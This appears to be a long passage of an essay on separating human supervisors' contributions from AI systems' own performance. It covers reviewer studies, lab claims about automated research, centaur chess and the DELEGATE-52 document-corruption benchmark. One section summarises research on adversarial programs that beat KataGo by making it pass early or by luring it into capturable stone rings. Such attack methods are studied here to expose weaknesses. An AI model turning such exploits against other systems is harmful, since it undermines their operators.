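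The planted errors may have been easier to spot than the agent's own, but with so few cases the difference between 55% and 65% could also be chance. The comparison matters because the accountant won't mark every entry after the test ends. Planted errors will then be the only ones the tester can locate for certain, so they need to resemble the agent's real mistakes. They should also be rare, since a reviewer who keeps finding errors will probably look harder than usual. The tester should remove them all before anyone relies on the accounts.

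Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more entries than she spoils, which requires a catch rate above *af*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *f* is the false override rate. In the example, that is 0.96 × 0.01/0.04, or 24%. The required catch rate rises as the agent improves, so a careful reviewer can start to lower accuracy even if she performs as well as before. If the agent's accuracy rose to 99% and she still spoiled 1% of right entries, she would have to catch 99% of its errors to break even.

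### Whether reviewers stay attentive

Reviewers may also check less carefully as the AI improves. In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whether each candidate was good enough at mathematics to be interviewed. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

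He randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one of three AIs, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. He told recruiters who had an AI roughly how accurate it was. The results below come from the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

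| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the weaker AI may have slowed people down, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of sections of each application that recruiters opened, didn't clearly differ.

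There is only weak evidence that recruiters were more accurate with the weaker AI than with the better one. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap was larger on a score that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the others.

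Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have influenced the recruiters more than the accuracy did.

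Collins also notes that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. They overrode 26% of them and were almost 11 points less accurate than the AI. Those two figures imply that about 18% of their decisions were harmful overrides and 8% were helpful ones, for a catch rate of about 52% and a false override rate of about 22%. The same calculation for the 75% AI gives a catch rate of 95%, which is hard to believe for people who were right 72% of the time alone, so both estimates are rough. A tester who logs every recommendation and decision can count the overrides directly.

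Experienced recruiters also made harmful overrides. The AI that was always right raised their accuracy by only 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 points for less experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes the difference to experienced recruiters relying more on their own judgement. That reliance may help when the AI is weak, but a tester shouldn't assume that a more senior reviewer will improve the result.

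### Getting the right cases to the reviewer

Often nobody has time to review everything, and a supervisor can correct only the errors in the work she sees. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini, over 420 online participants, and questions on expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception.

On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the human participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using people's answers where the AI seemed unsure raised the score to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised the score to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions,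 its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Even when people did see the cases the AI was unsure about, they struggled to catch its mistakes. On 122 questions where the AI had little confidence, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised this to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question. Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions, but by only 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, and that smaller rise could be chance.

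The researchers also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but produced no right answers on the deception questions. The AI had split the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the speaker was acting suspiciously. A supervisor who sees only selected pieces of an agent's work could miss a problem in the same way.

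Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is getting the right decisions to people and helping them catch the AI's mistakes. Their study used only one model and participants who were not experts, so a bookkeeper checking a ledger might do much better. Still, when a supervisor sees only some of the work, the tester should measure both the share of errors that reach her and the share of those that she corrects. If half the errors reach the bookkeeper and she corrects 60% of them, the overall catch rate is 30%. Training her to correct 80% would raise it to 40%, while sending her every error would raise it to 60%.

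### Two laboratory claims

Leading AI companies have begun to publish claims about supervised work by their own systems. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a required success rate or limit how much direction people can give, so it's hard to see what result would have refuted the claim.

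OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents had succeeded at 70% of such tasks (an invented figure), fewer than 35% of the tasks would have succeeded with no human intervention.

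Some of the tasks that people helped with might have succeeded without help. OpenAI doesn't break the interventions down by type, so answering one question counts the same as rewriting the code. The figure also covers tasks of 4 to 8 hours, whereas the definition extends to a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably needed more help with the longest tasks. The analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and this omission could raise or lower the success rate.

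OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. That figure measures how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The company next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Success at well-defined tasks under a researcher's direction is weak evidence that a system could do this, because choosing the question is part of what the researcher now does.

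Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This figure covers work under human supervision.

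Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If a model correctly labelled all the work Claude led as Claude-led, but also mislabelled 13% of the rest that way, the reported share would be 26% when the true share was 15%. The February figure suggests that such mistakes were rare then, because that error rate would have produced a figure of at least 13%. They could have become more common since, if Claude now does more of the work on projects that people lead. Anthropic could check by asking the researchers involved to rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings.

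The share of projects that Claude leads can also rise without Claude taking over work that people used to do. If researchers lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the projects. Leading a project also doesn't mean completing it correctly, so to judge how much Claude depends on its supervisors, an outsider would need to know how many of the projects it led succeeded and what people had to correct.

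## What game-playing systems have shown

A match between two chess programs doesn't require the logs, restarts and planted errors needed to separate a supervisor's work from the system's own, because nobody helps either side once play begins. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so there is no grader to make mistakes, and the programs can play thousands of games without supervision.

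People and chess programs have also played together since 1998, in teams that players call *centaurs*. Chess therefore has records of people alone, programs alone and the two together, from a period when programs went from rivalling the best players to far surpassing them.

### Elo ratings

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one side's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, its expected score per game is

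***E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))**

A program rated 2700 that plays one rated 2500 has *D* = 200 and an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Over 100 games it should score about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, since the formula doesn't distinguish between them. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

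Programs can play so many games so quickly that chance has little effect on the average score. Over 1,000 games, its standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. But the games have to differ, and two programs that always choose the same move in the same position would play the same game every time. Testers therefore start the games from many different openings and usually have each program play both colours.

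A rating only describes results against a particular pool of opponents. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered a chess program on the website Lichess. It earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Other programs may also be better than people at exploiting the program's occasional tactical mistakes.

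### The network and the search

Most strong chess programs have two parts. A neural network estimates how good a position is, and a search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, applying the network to the positions it reaches. A rating for the whole program doesn't show how much each part contributed.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They used Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, to rate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They then trained a network to predict these ratings. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the move with the highest rating. The table gives Elo ratings from a tournament in which each pair of engines played 400 games.

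| Engine | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, about 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

Search adds 440 points to Leela Chess Zero's rating, bringing it to 2858. By the Elo formula, Leela with search should score about 93% against the same network without it. Crediting the network alone with the 2858 rating would be much the same mistake as crediting an AI alone with the score of a human-AI team.

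The network's 2299 rating also depends partly on search, because it learned from evaluations produced by Stockfish's searches. That help came before play began, so it counts as training, but the network also had help during play. It has no record of earlier moves, so in an overwhelmingly won position it may rate several moves as equally good, switch between plans and fail to win. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network gave each a more than 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed.

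Nobody intervened by hand, so the ratings are unaided scores for an AI system made up of the network, the rule and Stockfish. They are not evidence that the network can finish a won game by itself. The rule probably had a modest effect, since it applied only when the game was nearly over, but measuring that effect would require games played without it.

How much search seems to matter can depend on the test. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network solved 95.4% and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in the tournament. A puzzle tests whether the player can find one correct sequence of moves, while a full game also tests whether it can play dozens of moves without a bad mistake.

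### Centaur chess

In June 1998, in León, Spain, the world champion Garry Kasparov drew a six-game match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but the result suggests that an engine can hide differences between the people who use it.

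Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, known as PAL/CSS, in which entrants could use any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs using three computers won the first, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov concluded from this result that weak players with a machine and a good process for using it could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

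The result fits Kasparov's explanation, but also others. The amateurs may have done well because they ran three computers, prepared their openings better or were lucky. To measure what the amateurs themselves contributed, somebody would have had to enter the same three computers with a simple automatic rule for choosing between their moves.

Later evidence supports part of his explanation. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) describes a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. The two did not correspond, which suggests that chess skill was not what made someone a good centaur. Krakowski and colleagues speculated that technical skills, such as configuring the engine, mattered more.

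Tournament places depend on who entered, so Regan assessed the moves themselves in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used the 2013 engine Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. An earlier version of his study used Rybka 3, which may have favoured the centaurs because many had used earlier versions of Rybka.

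Centaurs took 42 of the top 50 places and 85 of the top 100 in the ranking by how often moves matched Stockfish 4's choice. They took slightly fewer places than the engines in the ranking by average error, which is how much worse a move was than Stockfish's choice.

The two measures can easily rank players differently. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.1 pawns on each of the others, while an engine matches on 60 and loses 0.05 pawns on each of the others. The centaur matches Stockfish more often, but its average error is 0.03 pawns, compared with 0.02 for the engine. Average error is closer to what decides games because it accounts for the size of the mistakes.

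However, the comparison on error may be unfair to the centaurs, because the engines' best results came from test matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle events allowed 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game, plus a few seconds per move. The comparison on agreement has problems too, because a person who consults several engines may choose the moves most engines rate highly, which Stockfish 4 would probably rate highly as well. Lists of top places also favour whichever group has more variable results. So Regan's analysis shows that centaurs chose moves differently from engines, but it doesn't show whether the person improved the play.

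### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein built an artificial centaur that could play enough games to study. In place of the human, they used Maia, a network trained on human games to choose the moves people would. It plays at a rating of about 1900, a strong amateur level. Its partner was a version of Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Neither used search. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed.

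In the main experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong engine looking one move ahead | 0.48 |
| Team managed by the same engine at its best setting | 0.50 |
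| Team managed by a network trained for the job | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 0.80 |

All four managed teams beat Maia alone, so adding Leela improved the result even though Leela was the weaker player. Picking between the two at random produced a score between theirs, so the gain came from choosing well when to follow each player.

To train the network, the researchers played the game on from both moves at each disagreement and recorded which did better. The network saw only the position, not the two moves, and seems to have learned which kinds of position suited each player. It did better than the strong engine, even though that engine would have scored 0.94 playing for itself at its deepest setting. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine chose moves that it could have followed up well but Maia and Leela could not.

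The oracle could simulate the rest of the game, including the opponent's replies, before choosing. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its score as a sign of how much the two players could achieve with perfect management. But some of the gain probably comes from foresight alone. If two equally good moves each had an independent 40% chance of leading to a win, someone who could see both outcomes would win 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a game contains many such choices. Pairing Leela with a network that is as strong as Maia but doesn't play like a person would help show how much Maia's human style contributed.

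The researchers then paired Maia with three stronger versions of Leela, making the imitation human the weaker partner, as a person would be today. Both the engine and the trained manager still beat Leela alone with the least unequal pair, but neither did with the other two. The oracle still made large gains, although it seldom followed Maia. A weak partner may therefore make a few valuable contributions that nobody can pick out from its many bad suggestions. These results also mean that the share of moves a person chooses is a poor guide to how much the person adds.

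No people took part in the experiment. A real centaur player could try out ideas on the engine, compare several engines and change their mind, none of which Maia can do. The experiment shows that a weaker player can add value through its choice of moves alone, but it doesn't show how much a person adds now.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Its world championship is therefore a contest between centaurs (humans working with engines), and they now rarely beat each other. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54% of the games in the 34th world final had finished by August 2026, and all of them were draws.

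Wins used to be common in correspondence chess. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards needed only two wins, one of which resulted from a clerical error.

Edwards gives examples of what a person could once add to an engine's analysis. In one game, the engines of the time gave their highest rating to a move that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. He found a rook move that led to a won ending too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In a 2017 game he played a new move that at first appears to lose a piece, an idea he describes as "human inspired and computer confirmed". In the 32nd final he tried a slow plan of moving his pieces around behind fixed pawns. Forcing one pawn advance took 37 moves. Forcing the next would have taken more than 50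 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw, so he changed plans and the game was drawn.

A champion chose these games, so they show that a person could sometimes improve on the engine but not how often. They also suggest that there is now less room to do so. One explanation for the draws in the 34th final is that the players no longer add anything to their engines' play. Another is that some players find better moves than their engines, but the opponent's engine defends well enough to draw. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, even a perfect player could not beat an opponent who avoids losing mistakes.

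Both explanations predict a score of 50%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating difference of zero. The result is like every pupil getting full marks in an exam because the questions were too easy to show whether some pupils know more than others.

The unfinished games may also turn out differently from the finished ones, because players can agree a quick draw in a dead position but will keep playing one they hope to win. If the 34th final has 17 players, the number the federation wants for the next one, it has 136 games, of which about 73 have finished. Even if those were a random sample, finding no wins among them would be compatible with a true rate of wins of up to about 4%.

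More wins wouldn't show what people add either, because no engine plays alone in the final. If one centaur beats another, the winning person may have contributed more, or may have had a faster computer. To measure what people add, an organiser would have to enter the same engines without them, on the same hardware and with the same time. The games could start from unbalanced openings, in which one side is close to winning, so that better play could change the result. Each pair would play every opening twice, swapping colours. The test would still need many games, because 136 games would measure the average score only to within about six percentage points if half of them had a winner.

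A person can make a centaur weaker than its engine by wrongly overruling the engine or making a clerical error, as happened in Edwards's final. Some people argue without any such test that a centaur must be at least as good as its engine, since the person can always play the engine's move, but this is guaranteed only if the person always does so.

The opposite view is that people now contribute nothing, or so little that a faster computer could replace them. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) says the person's main job was often to decide which engine to follow when several disagreed, and that a program can now do this too. It cites a system that combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero with different strategies and played better than AlphaZero alone. That result shows that software can do part of the person's old job, but not that people have nothing else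 to offer. Edwards still sees some hope in long manoeuvres of the kind he tried.

The draws are consistent with people contributing nothing or too little to change results, and they don't show which is true. Either way, matches between unaided engines already show that an engine can play chess well by itself, even if a person could still improve its play slightly.

### Beating the Go program KataGo

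A program can have a long record of unaided wins and still have a serious weakness. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free program first released in 2019, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it.

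The attacking programs learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they made only legal moves in the games. The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, at a point where computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers added a rule to keep KataGo from passing too soon, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

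They then trained a second attacker against the version with the new rule. This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

KataGo's search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The search relies on the network to judge the positions it examines, so it can go wrong when the network misjudges rings.

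These results contradict an assumption behind Elo ratings that one number per player is enough to predict every result. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. A rating describes results against a player's usual opponents, and KataGo's had not used this ring-building attack. If one opponent in 10,000 used it and always won, KataGo's average score would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

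People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. This worked well against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

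In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each row below gives the result of an attacker trained against one of these defences.

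| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research. All the attackers in the table used some form of ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer advised against reading much into which form a particular attacker finds. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less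 often when KataGo searched more.

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. Other designs may do better. *ResTNet* (2024; later version titled *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024) describes a network that mixes transformer and convolutional layers. It reports that the original attack succeeded about 70% of the time on average before this change and significantly less often after it. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network is still vulnerable to some ring positions. An attacker trained specifically against it would be a harder test.

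In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker usually found a way to beat it, at least when KataGo did little search. A tester who used only the old attacks would have declared the problem solved after every round. When a claim covers opponents who are looking for weaknesses, the tester therefore has to let someone develop new attacks after the system is frozen.

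Nobody knows exactly why KataGo misjudges rings. The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which the program plays only against copies of itself and so seldom meets a ring that an opponent has built on purpose. They don't rule out a complete defence, since resisting any one known attack takes little computing. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

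KataGo's record supports the claim that it beats the best human players in ordinary games, but not that it has every skill an amateur has. Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, so a novice sitting beside KataGo could have saved games that the program lost alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein's managers struggled to find this sort of rare but decisive contribution, and a tester who looked only at ordinary games would have concluded that the novice was useless.

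## What repeated language-model tasks have shown

A program starts each new game from a fresh board, whatever mistakes it made in the last one, but office work seldom resets this way. The charity's agent works on Tuesday from the ledger it left on Monday, so a wrong entry can spoil later entries that depend on it.

In ordinary use, people often keep a model's errors from carrying over into later steps without noticing that they do. A user reads a model's draft, deletes an invented figure and asks for the next section, and the model continues from the corrected draft. After twenty such exchanges, the model may seem to have done a long job, but a person checked its work between steps. The twenty good answers therefore don't show that the model could have carried on alone.

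### The compounding formula

The charity's pass marks came from multiplying the chances of getting each edit right. More generally, if a job has *n* independent steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the job, then

**success = *p*ⁿ**

If a model gets each step right with probability *p* = 0.99, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With *p* = 0.999, the chance is about 90%. A short test can easily miss this difference. Given 100 separate questions, the first model makes one error on average, and about 37% of the time it makes none.

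Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can finish at a given success rate *s*. The answer is ln *s*/ln *p* steps, where *p* is the model's accuracy on each step. This is like a time horizon measured in steps instead of hours. At a 50% success rate, the model that is right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps, and the one that is right 99.9% of the time about 693. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a gain that looks small on short questions can make a large difference on long tasks.

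They present the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody repairs an error. If someone repairs a share *r* of the errors before the next step, the accuracy per step rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. A person who repairs nine errors in ten raises it from 0.99 to 0.999, which raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. An agent that repairs its own errors at that rate gains just as much, so the final result doesn't show whether the person or the agent repaired them.

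The formula also fails when errors are correlated. In all three cases below, the model gets 99% of steps right on average.

| How the errors fall | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|
| Independently, 1% at every step | 37% |
| 2% at every step in half the jobs, none in the other half | 57% |
| Always at the same one step, never elsewhere | 0% |

The formula is too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain jobs, because more jobs are then free of errors, but it is too optimistic when errors cluster at certain steps and stop every job.

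### DELEGATE-52

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens to a document when a model edits it repeatedly and nobody checks the result. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, is a *relay*, a test in which each output becomes the next input.

One of its documents is the accounts ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers can score the result against the original without writing a reference answer. These two interactions make one round trip. The model starts the next round trip from the ledger it has just produced, and the full relay has ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

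The benchmark has 310 such work environments in 52 professional domains, including Python code, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits don't require. Most environments have fewer than ten edits, so the researchers repeated the edits in a shuffled order.

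For each domain, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. Ingredients count for 40% of a recipe's score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

After 20 interactions, the 19 models had lost half the content on average. The three leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had lost about 25%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% at the end of the relay. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models were ready (17 of 19).

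The leading models lost an average of 25% of the content by the end of the relay. IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* misreports this figure as how often the models corrupted data. Most round trips did little harm, but a few caused drops of 10 to 30 points or more, and these made up over 80% of each model's total loss. At least one such drop occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's.

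Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly altered it. Alterations are probably harder for a supervisor to spot than deletions. For example, counting the entries in a ledger would reveal that 30 were missing, but not that 30 had the wrong amounts.

### Predicting the long test from the short one

If each round trip damages the same share of the content still intact, a model's score after 20 interactions should be its score after two, raised to the tenth power. GPT 5 scores 91.5% after two interactions, so its score after 20 would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%.

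| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Observed after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All 19 models did better than this prediction, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were 0.4 points apart after one round trip, but after ten their order had reversed and they were almost 16 points apart. The short test didn't show which of the two would do better on long tasks. It was more useful for larger differences, since the top three models after two interactions were also the top three after 20.

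The models may have scored higher than predicted because their errors cluster in some documents. If a model keeps everything in half the documents and 82% per round trip in the other half, it scores 91% after one round trip and 57% after ten, not the 39% expected if every document lost 9% per round trip. The large drops fit this explanation. Kimi K2.5 had a large drop in 18.5% of its first round trips. If later round trips had carried the same independent risk, 87% of its runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 61% did. For GPT 5, the same calculation gives 80%, and the actual figure was 72%. Kimi K2.5's failures therefore seem to have been concentrated in fewer documents than GPT 5's.

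A short test can also hide the effect of working conditions. Removing the irrelevant documents improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. Each extra 1,000 tokens of document length lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. In a separate experiment with 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score ended at 58.7% and was still falling, though more slowly than at first.

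### Objections to the relay

One objection is that the models worked without tools and had to write out the whole document each time, even to change one line. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four GPT models a simple harness that could read files, write files and run code. On average, the models scored about six points lower with the harness than without it, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. They mostly kept rewriting files instead of using code to make precise changes, although GPT 5.4 used code much more often than GPT 4.1. The researchers say that this was not an optimised agent, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a better harness would help.

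Reversible edits are also unlike ordinary office work, where nobody would split a ledger and merge it again ten times. The benchmark leaves out edits that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and most of an agent's 200 monthly edits would change one entry and leave the rest alone. The loss per edit is probably much smaller for those. But a round trip can also miss mistakes. If the model files a taxi fare under food and then merges the categories correctly, the original ledger is restored and the error doesn't lower the score.

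The relay has no reviewer, so it suits claims about unaided work. For supervised work, the 25% loss is too pessimistic, because a bookkeeper would notice a badly damaged ledger well before the twentieth edit. But the relay also prevents the model from recovering by itself. Each session shows only the current documents, so the model can't know that an amount was different three edits ago. An agent with old versions of the ledger and bank statements could check. The relay therefore tests whether a model carries out instructions exactly, but provides little evidence of whether it can notice errors or recover from them. It also doesn't test whether the model can interpret vague requests, because the researchers wrote complete instructions for every edit.

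Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information, meant to help develop better tests. That seems a fair description of what the work can support.

The scores are also out of date. GPT 5.4 is from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Scores had risen quickly before then, from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which is 16 months newer. The 25% loss may not apply to current models, but the benchmark is public, so anyone considering one can run it.

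### Errors that breed errors

In DELEGATE-52, every edit began in a new session, so the model's earlier mistakes were present only in the document. In a long chat or agent run, the model's context also includes its earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues studied whether wrong answers in that context lead to more wrong answers.

In one task, the model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a failure can't be due to a bad plan or a missing fact.

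Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. By the compounding formula, its average accuracy per turn was at most about 95.5%, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which shows an effect of length. As the share of errors in the history rose, all of these models became less accurate, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*.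 They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors.

Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, but it makes a flawed run worse and harder to correct. A person who removes a wrong answer from the record may therefore prevent several later errors, but the log of interventions would contain only one correction.

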